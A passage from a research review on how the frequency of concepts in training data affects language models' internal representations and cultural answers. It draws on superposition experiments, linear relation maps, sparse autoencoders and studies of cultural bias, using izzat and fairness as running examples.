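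A network with too few dimensions can also merge two concepts. In another experiment, six features came in three pairs, and the two features in a pair always appeared together. When the features were present in fewer than about 5% of examples, the network kept all six directions separate. As they became more common, one pair after another merged into a single direction, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and the network lost the difference between the pair's two features, $a-b$. If izzat appears in the training text mostly alongside reports of honour killings, a model might likewise encode the combination and lose the distinction. The experiment alone doesn't show that this would happen, because izzat is present in far fewer than 5% of passages. But that network had only three features per dimension, and a language model probably has many more, so it might merge rarer concepts too.

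### Missing or noisy

The five-feature network drops its rare feature completely, but language models probably do this less often. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained similar networks on up to 10,240 features, with frequencies that fell off at different rates. They controlled the amount of overlap through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks or stretches the directions. With little overlap, the networks kept the most frequent features and ignored the rest, and the remaining error was close to

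$$L = \tfrac{4}{3} \sum_{i\ \text{ignored}} p_i$$

When the features overlapped a lot, the networks kept all of them, and the error came from interference between them. This error was roughly inversely proportional to the network's width (the number of entries in its vector).

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models and found strong overlap. If that is right, a language model is more likely to have a noisy representation of izzat than none. However, their argument is mainly about the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so it is better evidence about individual words than about concepts that a model has to recognise from context.

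Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, worked out when a network drops features and when it keeps them all. Their main experiments used 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were present in an average example. Narrow networks ignored some features entirely, even though nothing distinguished these from the rest. As the researchers widened the network, it represented more and more of them, until it reached a critical width and represented all of them. With $n$ features, of which $E$ are present on average, the critical width grows as

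$$m^* \sim E \log \frac{n}{E}$$

When the features had unequal frequencies, the critical width was larger, and widening the network let it represent more features, roughly from the most common to the rarest. Even in networks wide enough for every feature, the common ones occupied more dimensions and had less interference. The researchers approximate the variance of a feature's interference as inversely proportional to the number of dimensions it occupies.

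Guo and colleagues plotted this effect in networks where the most common feature was only about six times as frequent as the rarest. Word frequencies in real text differ by factors of many thousands, so the gap between common and rare concepts in a language model could be much larger. We can't use the approximation to estimate its size, because the approximation is accurate only when frequencies are fairly even.

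These results suggest that rare and frequent concepts should differ in how much added noise they tolerate rather than in probe accuracy, because a rare concept has a direction but is already subject to more interference. The length of a concept's direction would be a poor measure because findings on it conflict. Liu and colleagues found that more frequent features tended to have longer directions, while Guo and colleagues found that they had shorter ones. In both studies, the directions of more frequent features overlapped less.

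### Linear maps for facts

The toy networks do not involve language. The closest test in real language models is a study by Merullo and colleagues of how simply models encode factual relations. Theory gives some reason to expect simple encodings. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, by Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, shows that learning to predict the next token, together with the usual method of adjusting a model's weights, promotes linear representations of concepts. But Hernandez and colleagues, whose method Merullo and colleagues adopted, had found that a linear map worked for most subjects in only 48% of the 47 relations they tested. Merullo and colleagues asked whether the training data could explain which relations models represent linearly.

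The researchers studied 25 factual relations, such as countries and their capitals, companies and their chief executives, and musicians and their instruments. These involve 10,488 different subjects and objects. They left out a relation between landmarks and continents because the answer was Antarctica in 74% of cases, which could have distorted the map.

For each relation, they gave the model prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the", preceded by a few completed examples of the same kind. They recorded the vector $s$ for the subject, Miles Davis, and the vector $o$ from which the model produces the object, "trumpet". Between the two lie many layers of non-linear processing, written here as $o = F(s, c)$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt. The researchers measured how much each entry of $o$ changes when each entry of $s$ changes slightly, which gives a table of numbers called the Jacobian.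 They averaged the results over eight examples to get a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$:

$$W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\left[F(s,c) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\, s\right]$$

The relation is linear if $Ws + b$ approximates $F(s,c)$ well with the same $W$ and $b$ for every subject, including Miles Davis and Cat Stevens.

To calculate the causality score, the researchers run the map backwards. If $o'$ is the vector from which the model produces "guitar", the edit to $s$ that should turn Miles Davis's trumpet into a guitar is

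$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In practice they use an approximate inverse. The score is the share of such edits that succeed.

Merullo and colleagues then counted how often each subject and its object appeared together in the training text. The OLMo models come with tools for reconstructing the exact batches of training text in order, so the researchers could count co-occurrences up to each of eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, has no such record, so they searched its whole training corpus. Earlier research had found that such co-occurrences are a good proxy for mentions of a fact, although a passage that mentions both France and Paris may not include the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

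The correlation between co-occurrence and causality score was 0.82. The researchers also looked for the average number of co-occurrences above which a relation's score was reliably high, with a mean above 0.9:

| Model | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The paper's abstract reverses the first two, with about 1,000 for OLMo-7B and 2,000 for GPT-J, so their order is uncertain. The numbers are also less exact than they look. They equal $e^{7.0}$, $e^{7.6}$ and $e^{8.4}$ to the nearest whole number, which suggests that the researchers read them off a logarithmic scale in steps. A safer estimate is one or two thousand for the larger models and four or five thousand for the smallest. The smallest model needed the most examples, as one would expect from the superposition experiments, but three models are too few to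 establish a trend.

A relation can also lack a good linear map even when the model knows the facts. One model correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. The model must have had the information in a form that a single linear map captured poorly. A model might likewise answer questions about izzat well without having a simple direction for it.

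The link is strong enough that how often terms occur in a model's training data can be estimated from how linear its representations are. The poster *Linear structure of relations forms in LMs’ hidden representations*, by Merullo and colleagues, gives such estimates. The estimate was 57,867 for Emma Watson and Brown University (true count 80,660), 68,523 for India and the rupee (true count 36,055), and 575 for Nvidia and Jensen Huang (true count 1,603). All three are within a factor of three. This method could help with models whose developers keep the training data secret, but it only works for terms that belong to a factual relation.

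The study is observational, so the researchers did not add or remove training text. Common relations may also be simpler ones. A country has one currency and text about it is fairly uniform, while constellation names appear in fewer and more specialised texts. The researchers followed the same relations through training and saw linear maps appear as examples accumulated, which supports the view that frequency causes them to form. But the model was also improving in general over that period. Training otherwise identical models on different numbers of examples of the same relation would separate the effect of frequency from that of general improvement.

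### Counts and shares

Merullo and colleagues found that the threshold was about the same number of co-occurrences early and late in training, so the absolute number was a better predictor than the share of the training data. Two thousand co-occurrences is one per 20 million tokens in the first 41 billion tokens, but one per billion in 2 trillion, a share about 49 times smaller. If the share were what mattered, relations would have needed far more co-occurrences late in training.

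This matters for minority concepts, because a concept with a tiny share of a corpus can still have a high count if the corpus is large enough. The following illustration uses invented rates. Suppose "izzat" and "family" appear together once per billion tokens, and "fairness" and "taxes" appear together a thousand times per billion:

| Training tokens | "Izzat" with "family" | "Fairness" with "taxes" |
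|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 500 | 500,000 |
| 2 trillion | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 15 trillion | 15,000 | 15 million |

The second pair is always a thousand times more common than the first. With a threshold of about 2,000, a model trained on 500 billion tokens would probably have a good linear representation only of the second pair. The first pair reaches the threshold at 2 trillion tokens and is far past it at 15 trillion. By then, the difference on this measure may have vanished, even though the data is just as imbalanced. Recent models train on corpora of that size or larger, so many concepts that were too rare for earlier models may now be common enough.

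Growth on this scale won't help every language. Most languages in FineWeb-2 have fewer than 10,000 documents, so two words would have to appear together in more than a fifth of a language's documents to reach 2,000. Developers can repeat documents during training, but this adds no new examples of how people use the words. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, repeated moral statements left a more fragile representation than varied prose did, which suggests that repetition is a poor substitute for new text.

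In the toy networks, by contrast, a feature's share of the training data does matter. The researchers generate new examples at every training step, so even rare features eventually appear many times. Rare features still get less space because the space each feature gets depends on its probability relative to the others. Merullo and colleagues may have measured whether a model has seen enough examples to learn a relation at all, while the toy networks show how a model divides its space once it has learned everything it can. If both limits apply to the same concept, a larger corpus would give izzat a usable direction, but that direction would stay noisier than the one for fairness until the model also became wider.

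### The London boroughs

Merullo and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders, partly because finding interpretable features with them is not always easy. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, shows why this difficulty matters for rare concepts. The researchers trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. To check whether an autoencoder had a feature for a concept, they gave the model a phrase naming the concept and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any description.

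Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many areas, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest autoencoder. Someone relying on the autoencoder alone might have concluded that the model couldn't name the rest.

Frequency explains much of what was missing. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories, namely chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, and counted how often each name appeared in a sample of text like that used to train the autoencoders. Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. The point at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was similar across the categories, and it was slightly below

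$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

The largest autoencoder had about 12 million live features, meaning features that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The other 65% of its features never activated in that sample. A concept therefore needed to appear about once every 12 million tokens, or slightly less often, to have an even chance of having a feature. By the same rule, finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with about a billion live features.

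The autoencoders learned from text very similar to Claude's training data, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether rare concepts lacked features because Claude encoded them poorly or because the autoencoders had too few examples of them.

There is good reason to think that the autoencoder is at least partly responsible. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the training of an autoencoder as a problem of dividing up a fixed number of directions. Suppose concept $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of the data, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the error on it when the autoencoder spends $n_i$ directions on it. With $N$ directions in total, training minimises

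$$\sum_i p_i \, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

In the simplest case, each concept is either present or absent. The error on a concept is 1 without a direction and $\lambda$ with one, where $\lambda$ is the small penalty for using a direction. Giving the same concept more directions doesn't help. The first direction for a concept therefore reduces the total error by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so a model with $N$ directions does best by giving one each to the $N$ most frequent concepts. This holds even if the model encodes every concept equally well.

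The calculation is much like the one for the toy networks, so frequency may affect the results twice, once in the model and again in the autoencoder.

Some common concepts may also take up many directions. A concept may vary in several ways at once, so its representations form a curve or surface rather than a line. An autoencoder can then keep reducing its error by covering the surface with more directions. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues in which the most frequent concept behaved like this, an autoencoder with 100 million directions learned only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether this happens in practice. When they trained autoencoders on artificial surfaces where the strength of the concept also varied, as it seems to in real models, extra directions stopped helping after about two per dimension.

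Templeton and colleagues found that larger autoencoders divided common concepts into finer ones. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. An autoencoder might likewise have separate features for fair pay, fair trials and fair play before it had any for izzat. Counting features would then make the model's representation of fairness look much richer than that of izzat, whether or not it is.

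The autoencoder's threshold depends on a concept's share of the tokens, while Merullo and colleagues' threshold depends on how many times the concept appears. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a concept that appears once per billion tokens appears 15,000 times. That could be enough for a good linear representation, but an autoencoder with 12 million live features would almost certainly have no feature for it. A probe doesn't have this bias against rare concepts, because the researcher can supply as many examples of a rare concept as of a common one.

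### From facts to moral concepts

Merullo and colleagues left out non-factual relations such as the association between pilots and men, which doesn't correspond to the word "man" the way the capital of France corresponds to "Paris". Moral concepts raise the same problem, since even fairness often goes unnamed, as when a child complains that her brother got the bigger slice.

Counting a moral word can also greatly overestimate how often the moral concept appears. "Fair" can refer to skin, weather, hair or a funfair, and "honour" appears in university degrees, courtroom speech and promises to pay. Templeton and colleagues chose words with few other common meanings, but their search for the element lead still counted other uses of the word. The clean relation they found between frequency and features therefore comes from concepts chosen to avoid the kind of ambiguity that moral words have.

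People disagree about what a moral word covers, even when they use it in its moral sense. One writer calls a flat tax fair because everyone pays the same rate, and another calls it unfair because the poor can least afford it. Texts that name the capital of France agree, so each new example supports the same map. A model that reads a million arguments about fairness might learn several distinct concepts of it and when each applies, as the eleven San Francisco features would suggest. Or it might learn a single average that mostly indicates approval. The factual results don't help show which happens, because the relations they cover involve no comparable disagreement.

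A rare word may have a simpler representation for the same reason. Much English text that mentions izzat briefly explains it as "honour", which could give a model a consistent direction from few examples. That direction might score well on a probe but reflect how outsiders translate the word rather than how families use it. This kind of error wouldn't show up in the results on facts, because a model that links India to the rupee is correct whoever wrote the text it learned from.

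The thresholds are also averages over a whole relation. A linear map for capitals that a model learns mainly from France, Japan and Brazil may work for a country that the text seldom mentions. Similarly, a model could learn about honour from Spanish, Arabic and Turkish text and apply that to izzat. This would make its representations of rare concepts clearer than their frequency predicts, but it could also carry over features of Spanish honour that izzat doesn't share.

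A model also may not need a separate direction for izzat. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could identify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". It could assemble izzat the same way from family, reputation and shame, all of which are common in English. This would be enough to recognise most passages about izzat, but it would fail where izzat differs from the combination, for example in who may restore a family's standing after one member has damaged it. A model could learn such differences only from text that describes them.

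## How counts in the training data become cultural associations

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) traces what OLMo-7B, an open model, associates with different cultures back to documents in Dolma, its searchable training corpus. The study uses food and clothing, which are easier to count in a corpus than moral concepts. Its method, MEMOED, compares the model's output with its training text but doesn't examine the model's internal activity, so it can't measure how clearly the model represents a culture.

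### Tracing biryani to its documents

The researchers had OLMo-7B continue short prompts. Each prompt began with a sentence such as "My neighbor is Japanese" and led into what the neighbour probably likes to eat at dinner or is probably wearing. For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 continuations per topic, a third with "he", a third with "she" and a third with "my neighbor". A second model, Llama 3 70B, then picked out 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different items of clothing.

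For each item, the researchers searched for documents that could have taught the model to link it with a culture. Take biryani and India. A document is evidence for the link if it concentrates on India and mentions India near biryani. The researchers measured concentration with a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \log_2 \frac{\text{mentions of India}}{\text{mentions of all other cultures} + \epsilon}$$

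Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The ratio is 0 if the document mentions India as often as all other cultures combined, and −1 if it mentions India half as often. At 0 or above, the document counts if "India" or "Indian" appears within 2,048 tokens of "biryani", the length of the longest passage OLMo-7B can process at once. Between −1 and 0, it counts only if the two words are within two sentences of each other. Below −1, the document doesn't count.

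Suppose a biryani recipe page mentions India six times and Pakistan twice. The log ratio for India is log₂(6/2), or about 1.6, so the page counts as evidence that biryani is Indian. The log ratio for Pakistan is about −1.6, so the page doesn't count as evidence that biryani is Pakistani, even if the recipe comes from Karachi.

The next step is to calculate a contribution score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{documents linking biryani with India}}{\text{all documents containing "biryani"}}$$

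The researchers calculated this score for every culture for which the model had suggested biryani, including Pakistan, Bangladesh, Singapore and Iran. They then calculated each culture's z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average. They called an item *memorised* for a culture if the z-score was at least 2.6. Biryani met this threshold for India, but roast turkey did not meet it for any culture. When the model had suggested an item for five cultures or fewer, z-scores were too unstable, so the researchers instead assigned the item to the highest-scoring culture if its score was above 1/110.

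This procedure favours items that belong to a single culture. At most about one in eight numbers in any set can lie 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so an item that the model suggested for six or seven cultures can't pass for any of them. A dish that several countries share equally may also fail in all of them.

To check the results, Li and colleagues asked 257 people born in eight of the countries whether items were emblematic of their culture. The method's agreement with their answers was 0.845 for clothing and 0.670 for food, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreements arose because text can link an ordinary item with a country, as with the business suit, which was a memorised item for Japan.

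### Four kinds of association

Li and colleagues sorted the links between items and cultures into four kinds:

| Association | Meaning | Example | Share of food answers | Share of clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Training documents tie the item to this culture | Kimono for Japan | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Diffuse | The model suggests the item for at least 55 of the 110 cultures | T-shirt for anyone | 79.2% | 91.1% |
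| Cross-culture generalisation | The item is memorised for a different culture | Kimono for South Korea | 11% | 4% |
| Weak-association generalisation | The item is a broader version of a memorised one, or a variation on a diffuse one | Robe for Japan | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The researchers found the broader versions by asking an instruction-tuned version of OLMo to define each memorised item. If it defined a kimono as a kind of robe, they traced "robe" to "kimono".

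Memorised items make up 46% of the different foods the model named but only 4.1% of its food answers. For clothing, the figures are 26% and 0.8%. The model has therefore learned many specific associations that it rarely uses.

### Frequent and rare cultures

Cultures that appear in more training documents tend to have more memorised items. The rank correlation is 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Of the 110 cultures, 97 have at least one memorised food, but only 45 have a memorised item of clothing. The average culture has about 11 memorised foods and two items of clothing.

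Part of this correlation may come from the method, which counts an item as memorised only if enough documents link it with the culture. Items from a culture with few documents are therefore less likely to qualify, regardless of what the model has learned about that culture. The correlation also leaves much unexplained. About 42% of the food answers for Mexico were memorised items, compared with almost 30% for India and 11.5% for China, although China and India both appear often in the corpus.

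Citing work by Chang and colleagues, the researchers suggest that rare cultures have fewer memorised items because models keep forgetting what they learn and retain a fact only if it recurs soon enough. If so, how often a fact recurs would matter, whereas Merullo and colleagues found that the total number of co-occurrences mattered more for linear representations.

The more food or clothing documents a culture has, the more often the model suggests its memorised items in answers about other cultures, with correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing. Answers about cultures with fewer food documents also include more items memorised for other cultures (a correlation of −0.52), but for clothing there is almost no such relationship (−0.10). The model has memorised no clothing for Yemen, and about 21% of its answers about Yemeni clothing are items memorised for other cultures. *Cross-Lingual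 Transfer of Cultural Knowledge* (Zhang, Liao and Feng, 2025) reports that cultural knowledge also transfers more easily from one language to another when it is more frequent in the training data.

Not all of this borrowing is a mistake. Li and colleagues closely examined four items that were memorised for one country and suggested for another: the hijab (Iran, Saudi Arabia), biryani (India, Pakistan), churrasco, or grilled meat (Brazil, Chile), and the kimono (Japan, South Korea). Only the kimono's link to South Korea is clearly wrong. Pakistanis eat biryani and many Saudi women wear the hijab, but the method credits each item to the country that dominates the documents.

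In documents that mention the hijab, Iran and Saudi Arabia together, the main topics include politics, government and women's rights. The model may therefore have learned to associate the hijab with Iran largely from reports of a political dispute, rather than from women's accounts of why they wear it.

### Why shirts outnumber kimonos

The United States is one of the most frequent cultures in Dolma, so a lack of training text can't explain why nearly 96% of the model's clothing answers for it are generic items and only 3% are memorised ones. A better explanation is that generic items are so common that they remain the most likely answer even when the model has learned a specific one.

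The probability of an item, given a culture, is

$$P(\text{item} \mid \text{culture}) = P(\text{item}) \times \frac{P(\text{culture} \mid \text{item})}{P(\text{culture})}$$

The first term on the right is how common the item is overall, and the fraction is how strongly it is tied to the culture. Suppose that text mentions people wearing shirts 1,000 times as often as people wearing kimonos, and that a mention of Japan makes a kimono 100 times more likely but doesn't affect shirts. Even when Japan is mentioned, a shirt is still ten times as likely as a kimono, so a model that has learned these proportions perfectly will mostly answer "shirt".

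Li and colleagues found that almost every generic item of clothing was, on average, at least 1,000 times as frequent as the memorised items. This average of ratios exaggerates the typical gap because the rarest memorised items dominate it. If "shirt" appears a million times and two memorised items appear 100 and 100,000 times, the ratios are 10,000 and 10, and their average is 5,005. Still, more frequent generic items tended to appear in answers for more cultures, with correlations of 0.55 for clothing and 0.52 for food.

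A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. The sequences came in pairs that shared most of their tokens but differed in one part, which determined the correct ending. One member of each pair was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common ending when the prompt called for the rare one, relative to how often it got the common one right. This rate $R$ rose with the logarithm of the relative frequency $P$:

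$$R = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants, so each tenfold increase in relative frequency adds the same amount to the error rate. The error rate also rose when the distinguishing part made up less of the prompt. In Li and colleagues' prompts, the nationality is the only word that differs between cultures, so the prompts themselves may make generic answers more likely.

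Larger models made more of these errors, but in the toy networks that Guo and colleagues studied, wider networks represented more of the rare features. Both findings can be true because a model may encode a rare association and still give the common answer.

The artificial sequences had only one correct ending, but "a shirt" may well be a correct answer when the question is what a Japanese neighbour is wearing. Li and colleagues accept that generic answers aren't necessarily wrong, but consider them undesirable because they are uninformative. Whether they are undesirable depends on the purpose of the question. A novelist who asks what a Japanese accountant wears to work needs "a shirt", while someone asking about Japanese dress needs "a kimono". A more specific question can also bring out knowledge that a model otherwise leaves out. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable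 in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model correctly described pumpkins as green when the question named Japan.

### When a higher count makes things worse

More training text doesn't always help models handle Arab names. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models often don't handle the most frequent ones best. The researchers collected 58,086 names of places, people, foods and other things associated with Arab or Western culture, in both Arabic and English. They put these names into sentences based on social media posts and asked models to pick them out.

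In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B identified 95.6% of Western places but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English translations of the same sentences, it identified 99.9% of Western places and 98.6% of Arab ones. The gap in Arabic was 14 percentage points for women's names but less than one point for food.

Naous and Xu estimated how often each Arab name appears in training data by counting its occurrences in mC4, a corpus based on Common Crawl. Models generally did best on names that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times. They did worse on many names that appeared fewer than ten times, as one would expect, but also on names that appeared more than a million times.

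Many of the most frequent Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words, so counting the word overstates how often a model has seen it used as a name. The name of the dish *makloube* also means "flipped", and some villages have names that are everyday adjectives. Western names written in Arabic letters usually have no second meaning. When the researchers tested the most frequent Arab places, most models identified nearly 90% of those whose names had no other meaning, but even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% on the rest.

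Words in other languages that use forms of the Arabic script, such as Persian, Urdu, Kurdish and Pashto, add to the confusion. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab names that were frequent in these languages, especially names of places and foods.

Tokenisation also affects how well models handle names. Tokenisers often give a frequent word its own token and split a rare one into several. Models did worst on names that were a single token, particularly if the word had another meaning. Such a token enters the model as the same vector whether the word is a village's name or an adjective, so the model has to tell the two apart from context. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which turn more words into single tokens, did worse on these names than models with medium-sized vocabularies.

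Picking a name out of a sentence is much simpler than understanding a moral concept, but the same problems could affect izzat. Persian and Urdu spell the word the same way. It is also a man's name, and English news reports often mention Izzat Ibrahim al-Douri, Saddam Hussein's deputy. The word could therefore appear often in a corpus but rarely mean honour.

### Why models choose Japan

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, tested which country models choose when a question about culture doesn't name one. They wrote 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life in a place, and told models to choose the place themselves. They put the questions to eight models in 24 languages.

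The models usually chose a country where the language of the question is official. Apart from those countries, five models mentioned Japan most often and two mentioned the United States most often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned them equally. Even in English, the eight models together mentioned Japan more often than the United States:

| Country | Main language's share of Common Crawl pages | Mentions in English answers |
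|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5.2% | 2,893 |
| United States | 44.8% | 2,028 |
| China | 5.2% | 367 |
| Germany | 6.0% | 277 |
| France | 4.5% | 265 |
| Russia | 6.1% | 57 |

Japanese and Chinese have almost the same share of pages, yet the models mentioned Japan about eight times as often as China. The amount of text in a country's language therefore doesn't predict which country a model will mention. The amount of text *about* the country might be a better predictor, since much English writing describes Japanese food, manners and films. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues didn't count such text, so their table can't rule out frequency as an explanation.

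Their comparison of models before and after post-training is stronger evidence that pretraining frequency isn't the whole explanation. They asked the English questions to eight open base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The base models mentioned the United States 299 times on average and Japan 148 times. After post-training, the United States averaged 343 mentions and Japan 341, while mentions of India fell from 146 to 92. Both versions of each model learned from the same pretraining text, so word counts in that text can't explain the change.

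Much of the change occurs in supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example answers. In OLMo-3 7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 at this stage. Part of that rise is due to the base model failing to name a usable place for 608 of the 1,320 questions, but mentions per answered question still rose more than sixfold. In OLMo-2 7B, the same stage mainly increased mentions of the United States, from 97 to 520. This difference suggests that the choice of examples matters. Frequency might still be the cause if the fine-tuning examples mention Japan often, but the researchers didn't examine them.

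They made this comparison only in English and gave the base models a different prompt, which included sample answers about two other countries. When they gave three of the post-trained OLMo models this prompt, the preference for Japan and the United States largely remained. The developer's choice of data may also matter earlier in training. *Camellia* (2025), a test of how models handle cultural names in Asian languages, found that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

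A model that often uses Japan as an example doesn't necessarily answer questions about values as Japanese people do. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a survey of cultural values and found that most models' answers were closest to those of the United States when the prompt named no culture. The models had trouble matching Japanese answers even when told to. Models may often describe Japanese culture, while American assumptions shape more of their own answers.

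### From dishes to moral concepts

None of these studies shows that changing the number of documents about a culture changes a model's output about it. Cultures that appear often in the training data differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how much tourists and journalists write about their food. To test for cause, researchers have to change the training text. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which researchers choose test questions, find the training documents that seem relevant, edit them, and retrain the model from an earlier point on the edited text. The paper tests this method on factual knowledge and gender bias. The results added to the evidence that co-occurrence affects behaviour, but the identified documents did not fully explain the models' abilities and biases. Researchers could use the same method to remove the link between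 biryani and India, or between izzat and family, and measure what changes.

The evidence from MEMOED also comes from a single model family. Li and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on a newer version of OLMo-7B and found correlations of 0.83 for food and 0.59 for clothing. But this check covered only ten cultures, chosen from those with the most and the fewest different items, and choosing extremes tends to inflate a correlation. OLMo-7B is also small by current standards. Several times as much training text would contain many rare associations often enough to pass the thresholds for linear representations, though the model could still give generic answers instead.

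Writers usually name a meal or garment they describe, but izzat often goes unnamed, as in the Nepali interviews. If the researchers asked OLMo-7B what a Pakistani neighbour considers wrong, it might well answer "lying" or "stealing". Those answers would be as generic as "shirt" is for clothing, and just as likely to be true.

MEMOED would also handle a shared moral concept badly. If the model mentioned izzat only for India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the rule for rarely suggested items would assign it to whichever country scored highest and count its appearance in answers about the other two as borrowing. A better test would have people who live by izzat identify passages where it shapes what someone does, whether or not the word appears, and then count those passages.

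## How models encode different cultures and where the information is lost

OLMo-7B has learned many associations between cultures and their food or clothing that it rarely uses in its answers. A model may therefore have knowledge about a culture even when its answer is generic or wrong. To find out where the information is lost, researchers have to look at the model's internal activity, or change that activity and see whether the answer changes.

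### Two explanations for a wrong answer

Suppose a user describes a family in Lahore that breaks off a daughter's engagement after her fiancé's brother goes to prison. The user asks why, and the model answers that the family was worried about money. One possible cause of this answer is *missing representation*, meaning that the model's activity doesn't distinguish a threat to izzat (honor) from a threat to income. The other is *failed readout*, meaning that the activity distinguishes the two, but later processing produces a more common explanation instead.

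The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | Missing representation | Failed readout |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to tell the culture or concept from similar ones | Little better than guessing | Accurate |
| Offer the right answer among several options | The model still does badly | The model does much better than without options |
| Name the culture in the prompt, or strengthen its direction inside the model | Little improvement | Clear improvement |

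Some cases fit neither explanation. A model might distinguish Finnish mythology from Greek but never have learned the name of the Finnish household spirit. A probe for the culture would then succeed, but the model would still get the name wrong. The error would come from the missing fact rather than the readout.

### How CulTrace describes each layer

In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026) turned the activity of each layer of a language model into English sentences. They adapted LatentQA, which trains a second language model, called the decoder, to answer questions about the vectors of the model under study. They trained 102 decoders, one for each layer of three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each.

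The model under study reads a question, such as which snacks people in South Korea eat most often at shopping malls, and then an instruction to give a single term and explain it. The researchers record the vectors at the instruction rather than at the question, so that the decoder can't just repeat the question. They then insert the vectors into the decoder and ask it what the assistant is thinking about.

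In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the decoder's descriptions of the first few layers were irrelevant remarks about infinity and time. For layer 8 it described a popular snack, for layers 10 to 14 a snack in Japan, and for layer 18 Korean snacks. At layer 22 it named hotteok, a filled pancake, which was also the model's final answer. For other questions, the descriptions also generally moved from the topic to the culture to the answer.

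Yu and colleagues repeated this with 4,020 questions about ten countries from BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge. They also asked the decoder directly which culture the assistant was thinking about, and averaged its accuracy over all layers. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Country | Mean layer where the country first appears | Identification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| China | 12.8 | 0.51 |
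| United States | 13.2 | 0.38 |
| Spain | 13.9 | 0.53 |
| South Korea | 15.5 | 0.50 |
| Indonesia | 15.6 | 0.48 |
| Greece | 15.8 | 0.53 |
| Iran | 16.5 | 0.40 |
| Ethiopia | 17.9 | 0.44 |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | 0.22 |
| Algeria | 21.9 | 0.07 |

Algeria also came last on both measures in the other two models. Yu and colleagues conclude that models identify less-represented cultures in later layers and confuse them more. But the questions name their country, so the model doesn't have to work out that a question is about Algeria. The layer numbers measure when information about the country becomes readable a few words later, at the instruction. The researchers also didn't test whether late identification makes a wrong answer more likely.

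The decoder may be responsible for part of the difference between countries, because it is also a language model and may name some cultures more readily than others. In Ministral 8B, the decoder's most common wrong answer was the Inuit for nine of the ten countries. In Gemma 3 4B, the Maasai were among the five most common wrong answers for all ten. Neither people dominates the web, so these errors look more like biases of the decoder than cultural defaults of the model it describes. The same biases could make the decoder name other peoples, such as Algerians, too rarely. Still, there is good evidence that the descriptions aren't pure invention. From layer 6 onwards, they matched the model's own explanations better than descriptions made from random noise or from the model's activity on science questions.

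The scoring also counts vague answers as wrong. "North Africa" was one of the decoder's most common errors for Algeria, and "Caucasus" for Azerbaijan. Other common errors for the two countries included France, Morocco, Russia and Turkey. This suggests that a country may be hard to identify because it resembles better-known neighbours or has historical ties to larger powers, not only because it is rare in the training text.

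### Why the United States scores low

Frequency alone does not seem to determine how clearly a model represents a culture. If it did, the United States should be the easiest country to identify. In Llama 3.1 8B, the United States appears early but ranks eighth of the ten countries in accuracy, below Ethiopia. It also ranks eighth in Gemma 3 4B, with an accuracy of 0.24, but first in Ministral 8B.

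Yu and colleagues connect the low scores to earlier findings that models default to an American setting when a prompt names no country. People in Ohio write "lunch", not "American lunch", so a model trained on their writing may represent the lunch without marking it as American. A very common culture could be hard to identify because the text seldom labels it.

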